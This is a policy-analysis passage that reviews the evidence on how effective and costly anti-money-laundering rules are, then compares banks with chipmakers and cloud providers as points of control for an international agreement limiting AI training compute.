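Pietschmann and Walker (2011) produced the best-known global estimate in *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking*, a study for the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). They estimated that criminals had about $1.6 trillion available to launder in 2009 and that governments seized or froze about 0.2 percent of it. By comparison, governments seized more than 20 percent of the world's illicit opiates and more than 40 percent of its cocaine.

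The $1.6 trillion is an estimate by Pietschmann and Walker, who combined earlier estimates by academics, companies and campaign groups, covering different crimes and countries, and arrived at a range of 2.1 to 4 percent of world GDP. The figure for seizures comes from US government data, which showed about $3.1 billion seized in 38 of the 62 countries examined. More than 80 percent of that was in North America, which may reflect good record-keeping there as well as good police work.

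| Estimate of money available to launder in 2009 | Share that $3.1 billion represents |
|---|---|
| $2.3 trillion (top of the range) | 0.13% |
| $1.6 trillion (best estimate) | 0.19% |
| $1.2 trillion (bottom of the range) | 0.25% |
| $580 billion (drug trafficking and other transnational organized crime only) | 0.53% |

The share seized is below 1 percent in every row. True seizures would have to be about five times the recorded amount to reach 1 percent of the best estimate. So it is fairly safe to say that governments seize little of this money, but the exact figure of 0.2 percent is not reliable.

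*Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (2016), by the EU police agency Europol, gives higher figures. Europol estimated that between 2010 and 2014 EU countries froze 2.2 percent of criminal proceeds and confiscated 1.1 percent. It asked the national offices that trace criminal property for their records, and 21 supplied figures for frozen assets but only 15 for confiscated ones. The average country froze €96.3 million a year, or about 0.018 percent of GDP. Europol assumed that the same share applied to the whole EU, which gave €2.4 billion. It then divided this by €110 billion, an outside estimate of what illegal markets in the EU earn each year, to get the 2.2 percent.

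The average left out the highest and lowest figures for each year. The highest was never below €4.4 billion and was €9.1 billion in 2010, so in every year a single office reported freezing more than Europol's estimate for the entire EU. Although leaving out extreme values is reasonable when describing a typical country, it is a poor way to estimate a total. The highest figure alone would have put the frozen share at 4 percent or more.

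The estimate of criminal proceeds used as the denominator matters just as much. The €110 billion is about 0.9 percent of EU GDP, whereas the UNODC study's estimate for all criminal proceeds was 3.6 percent of world GDP, partly because it included more kinds of crime. With the UNODC percentage, Europol's confiscation rate would fall from 1.1 percent to about 0.3 percent. Courts usually confiscate property three to six years after the police freeze it, and money returned to victims before the final judgment often doesn't count as confiscated.

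Ronald Pol makes the harshest use of such figures in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), which argues that the policy affects less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances. *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes his main calculation, which is that governments intercept about $3 billion of $3 trillion in criminal funds each year, while firms spend more than $300 billion on compliance, a hundred times the amount intercepted. The post concludes that governments should scrap the main laws.

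Pol admits that the data are poorly validated and that his findings cannot be definitive. Even with better data, the ratio of costs to money seized could be too harsh or too generous. It could be too harsh because it leaves out the value of preventing and punishing crime. A city's police department costs far more than the stolen goods it recovers, but few people would judge it by that ratio, because preventing and punishing crime is its main purpose. The ratio could be too generous because some of the $3 billion would have been seized without any help from banks, for instance when police found cash in a raid.

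In *Can the AML/CTF systems be evaluated without better data?*, Levi, Reuter and Halliday (2018) found no credible estimate of the total amount laundered, either worldwide or in any country, and concluded that reducing that total is not a plausible measure of success. Europol also warned that many estimates of criminal proceeds are "mythical numbers", a phrase it took from a 1984 article by Reuter, but then used such estimates itself.

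Officials keep citing these results. A 2020 European Commission report on confiscation cited Europol's figures, rounded to 2 and 1 percent, according to *Commission Assesses EU's Asset Recovery and Confiscation Regime* (Wahl, 2020). At a meeting in October 2023, a UNODC official said that countries confiscate less than 1 percent of drug proceeds, and another speaker asked for "more and better data" (CND Blog, *CND thematic discussions session 4*, 2023).

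Fraud is one area where the share of criminal money stopped can be measured reliably, because victims know what they lost. In the year to September 2025, victims reported $362.6 million to a FinCEN program that tries to stop stolen money as it moves abroad, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). FinCEN's partners froze half of it, and about 26 percent went back to the victims. These cases are unusually favorable because the victims complained and the program accepted their cases, whereas people who buy drugs don't report their payments to the bank. Still, the result suggests that banks and governments can stop a lot of money when somebody quickly tells them which payment to look for.

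### How often investigators use the reports

American firms filed 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports that year, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. They also filed 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions. About 1.25 million of the suspicious-activity reports, roughly a quarter, mentioned customers splitting up transactions to avoid the cash reports ("structuring"), according to FinCEN.

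The usual evidence that most suspicious-activity reports are useless comes from the banks. The Bank Policy Institute found that banks in its study reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed more than 640,000 reports, about 4 percent of which led to any follow-up by law enforcement. If the 4 percent rate held for all the reports, about 25,600 led to follow-up, or one for every 625 alerts.

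The institute is not neutral. Banks with more than $100 billion in US assets support it, as it told a congressional hearing on changing the law (Bank Policy Institute, 2026). Its study, *Getting to Effectiveness*, did address a fair question, since Congress wanted reports to be highly useful and banks rarely learn which ones are. But a bank can only count the times an investigator contacts it, for example to ask for the underlying records. An agent who finds what she needs in a report in FinCEN's database may never contact the bank.

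Government figures suggest much wider use. In a survey of six federal law-enforcement agencies, GAO found that about 72 percent of investigators had used Bank Secrecy Act reports between 2015 and 2018. This is compatible with the banks' figure, because if 25 investigators each use one or two of a thousand reports, all of them have used the system even though most reports go unused. Agencies searched the database 63.9 million times in fiscal year 2025, but some agencies search automatically, and a search may return nothing helpful.

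The tax agency's criminal investigators publish more detail than most. Of the cases they opened in fiscal year 2025, 11.7 percent began with a filing, nearly always a suspicious-activity report. Without those filings, the agents might never have looked at the people involved. The main suspect had at least one associated filing in 88.6 percent of cases, but that is a weaker measure because 66.8 percent had a report of a large cash transaction, and an honest restaurant owner could have dozens of those.

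FinCEN also reports that the share of active FBI investigations linked to either kind of report ranged from 15.1 percent for international terrorism to 47.6 percent for a program on organized drug crime. Across five major programs, about 20,000 suspicious-activity reports, or 0.4 percent of the year's total, named people the FBI was investigating. Hundreds of other agencies also use the database, so the share that helps somebody must be higher. The FBI arrested 5,957 people "tied to" reports, but this doesn't establish how many it would have arrested without the reports.

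About 1,400 users of the database answered FinCEN's latest survey, and 90 percent said the data helped them identify new leads. FinCEN warns that the response rate was below 80 percent and that nobody checked how those who didn't answer might differ. Investigators who gave up on the database because it didn't help them were probably less likely to respond.

The evidence is weaker for the cash reports. GAO found in 2024 that law-enforcement agencies had accessed only about 5 percent of those filed over the previous decade. An earlier GAO review cited a FinCEN analysis, which estimated that if Congress had doubled the reporting thresholds, banks would have filed 65 percent fewer cash reports and 21 percent fewer suspicious-activity reports in 2018. A report that nobody has opened may still matter in five years, when its subject becomes a suspect, as happened with the mayor in the Philippines,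 but it seems unlikely that all of the cash reports are worth keeping.

The government cannot tell from its own records whether banks' anti-money-laundering work is worth the cost. GAO found that federal agencies have no consistent way to track the outcomes of their work against illicit finance. They can count searches, arrests and convictions, but they cannot tell how many convictions depended on a bank's report.

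### Whether firms make the checks

Researchers can test compliance more directly by posing as customers. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman used false identities to request companies that would be hard to trace. They sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. International standards required these firms to establish who their customers were.

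They varied the emails at random so that differences in the replies could be attributed to the emails' content. Some customers looked harmless, while others came from countries associated with corruption or terrorism. Some emails mentioned the international rules, and others offered extra money to avoid the paperwork.

About 48 percent of the replies did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens were more likely to follow the rules than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Reminding firms of the rules did not make them more careful, and offering to pay more made them less likely to ask for certified documents. Firms often did not adjust to a customer's risk, though they replied less often to customers who looked like terrorist financiers.

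Some firms might have asked for documents later, since an email exchange is only the start of a sale. A firm that didn't reply might have spotted the risk or just missed the email. Most importantly, these firms were not banks, which regulators watch far more closely. The three researchers have since run a similar experiment on banks, requesting corporate accounts for companies that posed different levels of risk. The banks' answers varied surprisingly little with the risk, although the FATF's risk-based approach expects banks to scrutinize riskier customers more closely.

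These experiments are probably the best evidence on any of the four questions, because the researchers knew exactly which customers were suspicious, whereas an ordinary examiner sees only the files the bank kept. But the experiments only test whether a firm is careful with new customers, so they don't show whether it would notice suspicious payments years later.

In the FATF's ratings, which cover more of the system, countries do much better on technical compliance than on effectiveness. They do especially badly on the work of private firms. In 2022, after three decades of standards, the FATF reported that 97 percent of the countries it had assessed had only low or moderate effectiveness in preventing laundering through the private sector.

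It's less clear how much these ratings reveal about crime. *Anti-money laundering effectiveness* (Pol, 2018) argued that the FATF's "effectiveness" ratings do not really measure outcomes. One rating depends on how well a country investigates and prosecutes laundering, but a country might have few prosecutions because its officials are lazy or because it has few launderers. Levi, Reuter and Halliday similarly found that assessors made little serious use of data, so their judgments can be criticized as impressionistic or political. The three researchers did not conclude that the evaluations have no effect.

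### Whether the rules reduce crime

Bank checks can reduce a criminal's profit by making laundering more expensive, as well as by leading to seizures. Suppose a dealer launders $1 million a year. If governments seize 0.2 percent of such money, he can expect to lose $2,000. But if bank checks force him to hire a specialist who charges 10 percent instead of 5, he loses another $50,000. That is 25 times his expected loss from seizures, and Pol's calculation would not include it.

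The price of laundering is therefore worth watching, and the available evidence is discouraging. American officials have described Chinese money-laundering networks that charge drug cartels as little as 1 or 2 percent, far less than older brokers charged. The networks can afford this because they also sell the dollars to Chinese customers who want to avoid their government's limits on moving money abroad. Bank checks may still have made the older methods more expensive, but cartels have found a cheap alternative.

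*Drug Money and Bank Lending*, by Pablo Slutzky, Mauricio Villamizar-Villegas and Tomas Williams, examines a 2008 reform that made Colombian banks control the risk of laundering more strictly. After the reform, bank deposits fell in municipalities with a lot of drug trafficking relative to those with little, so the new rules seem to have driven some drug money out of the banks.

The researchers then traced the effect on lending. Banks that had relied on deposits from trafficking areas had less money to lend, and they cut credit even in places with little or no trafficking. Small firms that depended on those banks lost sales, investment and jobs, even though they had done nothing wrong.

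The Colombian study is good evidence that bank controls can change where criminals put their money, but it doesn't establish that traffickers sold less cocaine. A trafficker who can no longer use a bank might give up some business, or he might keep cash in a warehouse, buy cattle or pay a smuggler. These options are less convenient than a bank account, so he is probably somewhat worse off, but the study can't be used to estimate by how much.

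A second test, in American real estate, produced contradictory results. In 2016 FinCEN began requiring title insurers in Manhattan and Miami to identify the people behind companies that bought expensive homes without a mortgage. Sean Hundtofte and Ville Rantala found that such purchases fell by about 70 percent. Matthew Collin, Florian Hollenbach and David Szakonyi later studied the policy as it spread to more counties and found little sign of an effect, which they suspected was due to weak enforcement. Even a 70 percent drop would not show how much crime fell, since a buyer may want privacy for lawful reasons, and a criminal can buy a home in a different county.

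Comparisons between countries are harder still to interpret. Joras Ferwerda found in 2009 that stronger AML policy, especially international cooperation, was associated with less crime. But a country with honest courts and a competent police force is likely to have both good AML policy and less crime, whether or not one causes the other. *Great expectations but little evidence* (Verhage, 2017), which draws on interviews with Belgian compliance officers, concluded that the global system had not yet been evaluated. Given the newer studies, that judgment is now a little too strong for particular rules, but it still seems right for the system as a whole.

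### What it costs, and who says so

Most published estimates of the cost come from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software and data and so benefits if banks believe their present methods are expensive. LexisNexis Risk Solutions (2020) surveyed 898 decision-makers and put the worldwide cost of financial-crime compliance at $180.9 billion. Pol used a much higher figure, $300 billion, in the same year, although his references include several of the company's earlier surveys.

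One estimate put the European cost at $83.5 billion a year, based on interviews with 250 executives in five countries (FF News, *Anti-Money Laundering Compliance costs of $83.5 Billion a Year*). A year later, LexisNexis Risk Solutions (2018) put the American cost at $25.3 billion, based on about 150 respondents. It seems unlikely that Europe spent more than three times as much as the United States, where regulators have imposed most of the largest fines.

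| Estimate | Place | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| $83.5 billion (LexisNexis, 2017) | Europe | 250 executives in five countries |
| $25.3 billion (LexisNexis, 2018) | United States | About 150 decision-makers |
| $180.9 billion (LexisNexis, 2020) | World | 898 decision-makers |
| More than $300 billion (Pol, 2020) | World | Broad estimate from existing figures |

LexisNexis scaled up a small survey to reach its national estimate of £28.7 billion for Britain. It took the median cost among the firms it surveyed and multiplied it by the number of firms in each revenue band. The median is less sensitive than the mean to one extreme answer, but it can miss real spending. Suppose nine firms spend £1 million each and a tenth firm spends £91 million. Together they spend £100 million, but multiplying the median by ten gives only £10 million. Using separate revenue bands reduces this problem but doesn't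 eliminate it.

Unlike LexisNexis, GAO does not sell compliance software, and its cost estimates are lower. It examined 11 US banks and found that compliance cost the three smallest about 2 percent of their operating expenses in 2018 and the three largest less than 1 percent. The 2018 LexisNexis survey found costs of up to 0.83 percent of total assets at smaller firms. For a bank with $1 billion in assets and $30 million in operating expenses, GAO's 2 percent implies a cost of about $600,000, while the LexisNexis maximum implies $8.3 million. Eleven banks are too few to represent the country, and LexisNexis also surveyed investment and insurance firms, but a difference this large is a good reason to doubt the higher figure for an ordinary small bank.

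The time needed to write a report is in dispute too. A Bank Policy Institute survey found that banks spend an average of 21.41 hours on each suspicious-activity report, while FinCEN estimates 1.98 hours, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. Banks and credit unions filed about 2.8 million of these reports in fiscal year 2025. That would have taken about 30,000 full-time employees by the institute's figure and fewer than 3,000 by FinCEN's. The institute probably counted more of the investigation that comes before the form, which is a real cost. But its members are very large banks, so their average may not apply to a credit union with one compliance officer.

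Governments can also have an interest in cost figures. FinCEN now claims $10 billion in savings from deregulation, according to Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* (2026). That would be 40 percent of the 2018 LexisNexis estimate of costs for the whole US industry. Much of the claimed savings probably comes from companies that no longer have to report their owners, rather than from banks.

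None of these estimates includes what customers lose. Suppose a man in Minneapolis sends his parents $300 a month. His usual money-transfer firm loses its bank account, and he has to use one that charges 9 percent instead of 6. He loses $108 a year, which matters a good deal to a family on a low income. If this happened to 100,000 people, they would lose $10.8 million, which is tiny next to the compliance bill. Some customers lose much more, such as the owner of a small business that has to close because no bank will take it. The small firms in Colombia kept their accounts but lost credit because of the rules.

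Nobody has a good way to measure the loss of privacy from 26 million reports a year, most of them about people who will never be charged with a crime. Judge and Kashyap (2024) note that the system can restrict civil liberties in ways that are often not apparent, and that public and academic debate about it is extremely limited. They describe its American history as largely a "one-way ratchet", with aims and scope that kept expanding. Officials don't pay for the duties they add, but they may be blamed for the next scandal if they remove one. The US changes of 2025 and 2026 are an exception, but the government made them without much better evidence than it had when it imposed the rules.

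### How much crime the rules would have to prevent

The rules might be worth their cost even if governments seized almost nothing. The UNODC study reported that drug abuse costs society about twice what traffickers earn. If the same were true of all profitable crime, the crimes that earned $2.1 trillion in 2009 would have cost society about $4.2 trillion. A system that cost $180.9 billion a year would then pay for itself if it prevented a little over 4 percent of that harm, or about 7 percent using Pol's figure of $300 billion.

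These are rough figures from different years, and Levi, Reuter and Halliday distrust totals like the first one. The calculation is still useful because it shows how small an effect would be enough to justify the whole system. Crime can easily change by 4 percent from one year to the next for reasons unrelated to banks, and nearly every country has adopted AML rules, so researchers have few countries without them to use for comparison. From existing studies, researchers may not be able to tell an effect of that size from no effect at all.

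Pol's strongest conclusion therefore goes too far, because a low seizure rate is consistent both with a policy that fails and with one that prevents a modest but valuable amount of crime. But his critics haven't proved their case either. The people who impose these costs should have to show some benefit, and after more than thirty years they have shown mainly that investigators find the reports useful. This is a real benefit, since about one in nine of the tax agency's new criminal cases started with a filing, and the agency probably wouldn't have found all those suspects some other way.

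The evidence is more helpful on narrower questions, where it supports cutting back on routine cash reports, testing firms with fake customers, and paying more attention to how a bank's caution affects lawful customers. Governments could learn more at little cost. FinCEN could raise the threshold for cash reports to $20,000 for two years in a randomly chosen half of the country's counties and see whether investigators there opened fewer cases or lost more of them. FinCEN could also record which reports each agency opened and whether those reports changed the investigation.

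AML regulators would have to fit such tests into a decades-old system, but a government that deputized compute providers could include them from the start. It could send each provider test customers with suspicious stories, introduce the reporting duty in some places before others, and track every report.

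## Chips and clouds compared with banks as points of control

Testing compute providers with fake customers would take much less work than testing banks, because five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. The United States alone has more than 8,000 banks and credit unions, and anti-money-laundering duties also cover tens of thousands of other firms. An AI agreement could therefore deputize far fewer firms than the FATF system needs. But those firms would be useful as enforcers only if violators could not avoid them and the firms could tell what violators were doing.

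### Three tests for a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a stage in a supply chain where a government can control a product by controlling a few firms. A good one passes three tests:

1. Few firms work at that stage.
2. Their customers have no substitute.
3. The firms can see the thing that the rule limits.

The last two tests correspond to Kraakman's conditions about alternatives and detection. Banks fail the first test and do only moderately well on the others, because launderers have other options and banks see payments but not the crimes behind them.

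An international agreement could place controls at several stages of the AI supply chain. Foundries use lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, to make chips that other companies have designed. Manufacturers package each processor with high-bandwidth memory, which supplies it with data quickly, and assemblers build these packages into servers. Companies install the servers in data centers and use them or rent them out.

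### From lithography machines to data centers

The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. *Chinese Competitors Aren't Eroding ASML's EUV Core Monopoly* (Sirois, 2026) reports that the machines are sold out through 2028. Chinese companies are developing their own deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which are an older type. *China’s DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026) reports that analysts do not expect this to endanger ASML's dominance unless the United States intervenes.

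ASML easily passes the first two tests but sees almost nothing of what an AI agreement would limit. It knows who bought a machine, but not who will train a model three years later on chips made with it. Even a machine's location can be in dispute. *US raises alarm over possible EUV machine in China* (Chen, 2026) reports that the Trump administration told ASML in June 2026 it was concerned that an EUV machine might have reached China despite export restrictions. ASML insisted that it had never delivered one there (TechNews, *ASML 強烈駁斥華府指控，堅稱從未向中國交付 EUV*, 2026). Chips will be much harder to track than these machines, which weigh well over 100 tons.

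The foundry market is nearly as concentrated. TSMC, in Taiwan, had 72.5 percent of it in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) gives Samsung 5.9 percent and the Chinese foundry SMIC 5.4 percent. These figures include chips for phones and cars. TSMC's position in AI is stronger still, because it makes the main AI chips of Nvidia, AMD and Google. TSMC knows how many chips of each design it has made, which would be a useful check on the designers' records, but it doesn't know where the chips end up.

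Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) puts SK hynix at 50 percent of second-quarter revenue, Samsung at 33 percent and Micron at 18 percent. The order can change quickly. The investment bank Bernstein estimated from Korean export statistics that Samsung took the lead in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion to SK hynix's $7.6 billion, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. The companies' locations would matter more to a regulator than their ranking. Two are South Korean and one is American, so a rule on memory would need both governments.

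Chip design is harder to summarize because some designers keep most of their chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), from the research organization Epoch AI, counts chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei in "H100-equivalents", a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. Google-designed chips come to almost 4 million H100-equivalents, about a fifth of the world total. Nvidia supplied most of the AI computing power that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have acquired.

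Server assembly is a weaker chokepoint. Foxconn, the largest assembler, says its share of AI servers is around 40 percent, but Dell, Supermicro, Quanta and others do the same work, so a customer refused by one could try another.

The five largest American owners of data centers, often called hyperscalers, are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that they held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. All except Meta are major cloud companies.

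Cloud companies see the most of what AI developers do. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that billing records and basic technical data probably let a provider tell whether a customer is training a large model or running an existing one, and how much computation the job has used. Without access to the customer's code and data, the provider cannot currently check what data went into training or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Customers might also disguise their work, and the paper lists resistance to evasion among the problems still to solve.

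Some data-center companies lease out only space and power, so they can measure a tenant's electricity use but may know nothing about its computing. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips need more than 10 gigawatts, or about 670 watts for each H100-equivalent. The thousand chips that could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in twelve days would draw about 0.7 megawatts, as much as 500 or 600 American homes. That is too little to stand out on a power grid or in a satellite photograph.

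| Stage | Largest firms | Main substitutes | What the firms can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | None for the most advanced chips | Who buys each machine |
| Foundries | TSMC, 72.5% | Samsung, SMIC | Designs and quantities |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, 50%; Samsung, 33%; Micron, 18% | One another | Which chipmaker buys it |
| Chip design | Nvidia; Google, about 20% | AMD, Amazon, Huawei | The first buyer |
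| Server assembly | Foxconn, about 40% | Many other assemblers | The delivery address |
| AI computing power | Five US companies, 71% | Smaller clouds, or buying chips | The customer, the type of work and its size |
| Data-center buildings | Many operators | Any suitable building with enough power | Electricity use |

Of the firms in the supply chain, ASML comes closest to a monopoly but is furthest from the training run. Cloud companies are closest to the run, but their customers have more alternatives. An agreement would probably need manufacturers to keep track of chips and cloud companies to monitor what customers do with them.

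### Chips compared with money

Chips should be easier to control than money in some ways. Dollars are interchangeable, so once the Chicago dealer's $47,000 had mixed with other money in Dubai, nobody could identify the original dollars. A bank can also send money abroad in seconds. A chip is a physical object that has to be shipped, and its maker can give it a serial number. An inspector can count the chips in a building and count them again a year later.

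Factory records also give a government some idea of how many chips to look for, whereas nobody knows how much dirty money exists. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder. Epoch later found that Google's 5 million were about a quarter of the total, which implies roughly 20 million at the end of 2025. Both figures depend partly on analysts' estimates because companies often keep exact sales secret, but an agreement could require chipmakers to disclose their sales.

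Access to chips can change hands almost as fast as money. A company in Nairobi can rent chips in Norway one day and stop the next, and an inspector counting the chips in Norway would get the same number on both days. Owners can also resell chips, so a register that was correct in March may be wrong by June.

Money also passes through banks repeatedly, so a new duty on banks can apply to existing customers the next time they make a payment. A chipmaker may have no further dealings with a chip after selling it, so a new duty to check buyers would miss the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents already in use. In Kraakman's terms, the chipmaker can only be a bouncer, while a cloud company can be a chaperone that monitors the customer for months.

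Even a small gap in a register of existing chips would matter. If governments registered 99.9 percent of them, the missing 20,000 could carry out 20 simultaneous training runs, each at the draft treaty's limit. Each run would take twelve days at full speed, or a month at a more realistic 40 percent. The old chips will become a smaller share of the total as new ones arrive, but the missing ones could still provide the computation a violator needs.

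A trained model is also harder to recover than money. Police can freeze a bank balance years after the crime, and the criminal can then no longer spend it. A developer who hands over a finished model can keep a copy on ordinary disks. Banks can therefore help enforcement after a payment has gone through, but compute providers would have to notice a forbidden training run before it ended.

### Ways around the largest firms

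According to Epoch AI, Nvidia disclosed that its top four or five customers made up about half of its data-center revenue between 2024 and 2026. Nvidia could check those few customers thoroughly, but many of the other buyers get their chips through server makers and resellers. In those sales, Nvidia may not deal with the company that will use the chips, just as the New York bank deals with a bank in Hanoi and never meets the importer, and smugglers have taken advantage of this.

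Developers could also evade the controls by using smaller clouds. Chinese companies own just over 5 percent of AI computing power and the five hyperscalers own 71 percent, which leaves about 24 percent, or nearly 5 million H100-equivalents. Some of this belongs to large firms such as xAI. But if the average owner had 5,000 H100-equivalents, there would be almost a thousand owners, and an owner of that size could carry out several runs at the treaty's limit at once. A developer could also hide a forbidden run among plenty of lawful work, since Epoch AI finds that most AI computing power probably does not go to the leading AI developers.

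These smaller owners can be in any country. Heim and colleagues think oversight of compute providers would work only if many countries adopted it, because developers could otherwise move to places with laxer rules, as money launderers do.

China has its own supply of AI chips. In the year before April 2026, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, according to Epoch AI, at least by the chips' rated speed. China has only about 5 percent of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, but that is still a million, enough for a thousand runs at the limit. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad. An agreement would have no gatekeeper for Huawei's chips unless China joined, and then it would depend on the Chinese government to supervise Huawei, as the FATF depends on each state to supervise its own banks.

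A developer could also split a run among several providers. If 20 clouds each supplied 50 chips for twelve days, each would handle about 5 × 10^22 operations, half the reporting threshold suggested earlier for an AI reporting hub. Splitting a run this way is still difficult, but the Google DeepMind research on distributed training suggests it will become easier.

### Better algorithms shrink the forbidden run

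All these evasions become easier as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, estimates how fast this is happening. It combines the results of many tests into a single capability score for each model and relates the score to training compute with the equation

C = k ln F + b,

where C is capability, F is the number of operations used in training, k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms raise b, so a developer can reach the same C with a smaller F.

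Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Their estimates averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of about six each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24, in two years. The table compares this result with the lowest and highest central estimates from the individual LLaMA families.

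| Yearly improvement | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Time until the model falls below the 10^24 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 years |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.6 years |
| 20 times | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 1.5 years |

The full range of uncertainty is wider, from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement a year. The estimate also assumes that progress is equally fast for small and large training runs, which Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test. Progress might also slow under an agreement if researchers need large experiments to find better methods. But even the fourfold rate would weaken a fixed limit within a few years.

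Governments could keep lowering the limit. A limit of 10^24 operations today would have to fall to about 2.8 × 10^22 after two years of sixfold annual progress to rule out the same capability. A run that now needs 1,000 chips for twelve days would then need only 28 chips for the same period, and those fit into four ordinary servers. Cloud companies would have to investigate far more lawful customers, and a violator could avoid the cloud by buying the servers secondhand.

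Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set performance records, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said a legal threshold of 10^26 could miss capable models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. At sixfold yearly gains, about 15 months of progress would cancel out that reduction.

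*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user replied that the disclosure covered most of the year's models, so the strongest ones may have used more compute. The disclosure is a smaller problem for the draft treaty, whose limit is a hundred times lower than 10^26, than for laws that set the limit at 10^26. The worry for the treaty is how quickly that margin could disappear.

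One alternative is to limit what a model can do instead of how much computation went into it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, considers a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist to base voluntary limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan objects that this measure leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems and write code. According to Radar Digital, three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Anthropic would rather combine several tests of the finished model and let independent evaluators see developers' internal work.

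A limit on capability would not become outdated as quickly as one on compute. But a cloud company would need access to a model to measure its capability, whereas it can count operations from outside. The more an agreement relied on capability tests, the more it would need inspectors at the AI developers, and the less it could delegate to chipmakers and cloud companies.

### The gatekeeper's power over the state

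With so few firms, a regulator can supervise each one closely. If it had 100 inspectors, it could station 20 at each of the five hyperscalers. If the same 100 inspectors supervised American banks and credit unions, each would have to cover at least 80 institutions.

But large firms are also harder to punish. HSBC's size probably helped it avoid a conviction in 2012, and Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, a far larger share than any bank holds of the world's deposits. If a government shut down Google's data centers, hospitals, businesses and probably the government's own offices would lose services they rely on, so Google could reasonably doubt that the government would do it. Shutting down ASML would leave its customers with no other supplier.

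A limit on growth, like TD Bank's asset cap, would be a more believable threat. A government could bar a cloud company from installing more AI chips until the company fixed its controls. Existing customers would keep their service. But a government that thought it was in a race with other countries might be reluctant to hold back its leading company.

A gatekeeper can also influence the rules, since it often knows more about the technology than the officials who write them. ASML opposes the MATCH Act, a proposal in the US Congress to further restrict its sales of DUV machines to China. Its chief financial officer argued that the law would speed up China's development of competing machines, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. ASML has an interest in making this argument, since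 it expects about 20 percent of its sales this year to come from China, but it may be right. Huawei took the lead in China after tighter American controls led to a pause in Nvidia's official exports there, which suggests that using a chokepoint can encourage the substitutes that weaken it.

Some gatekeepers can withhold their services from governments too. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry, after press reports that the unit had used Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. No court or other government had ordered Microsoft to do this. An AI agreement that required cloud companies to cut off suspected violators would give the companies a legal reason to cut off governments more often. That would be valuable if a government was secretly training a forbidden model, but a small country whose ministries all used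 one American cloud would have little protection if the company cut it off by mistake.

Deputization could also increase this power by driving out smaller competitors. Heim and colleagues expected their proposals to have little effect on competition because they would apply only to very large jobs, costing at least tens of millions of dollars. The draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations is much lower. A run of that size costs about $560,000 at $2 per chip per hour, and many small clouds could handle it. These clouds would need staff to check customers and review alerts, and GAO's figures for banks suggest that such costs weigh most heavily on the smallest firms.

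If small clouds gave up AI work as a result, the hyperscalers' share would rise further above 71 percent. Violators would have fewer providers to choose from, but governments would depend even more on the companies they were supposed to supervise. A government could keep more small providers in business by checking customers' identities itself and sharing the results with them, but it would then have more companies to supervise.

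## What export-control law already asks of chip vendors, foundries and clouds

US export-control law already makes chip companies check their customers. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the companies that make, sell and rent out those chips have some of the same duties as banks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of the rules.

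### Selling with "knowledge"

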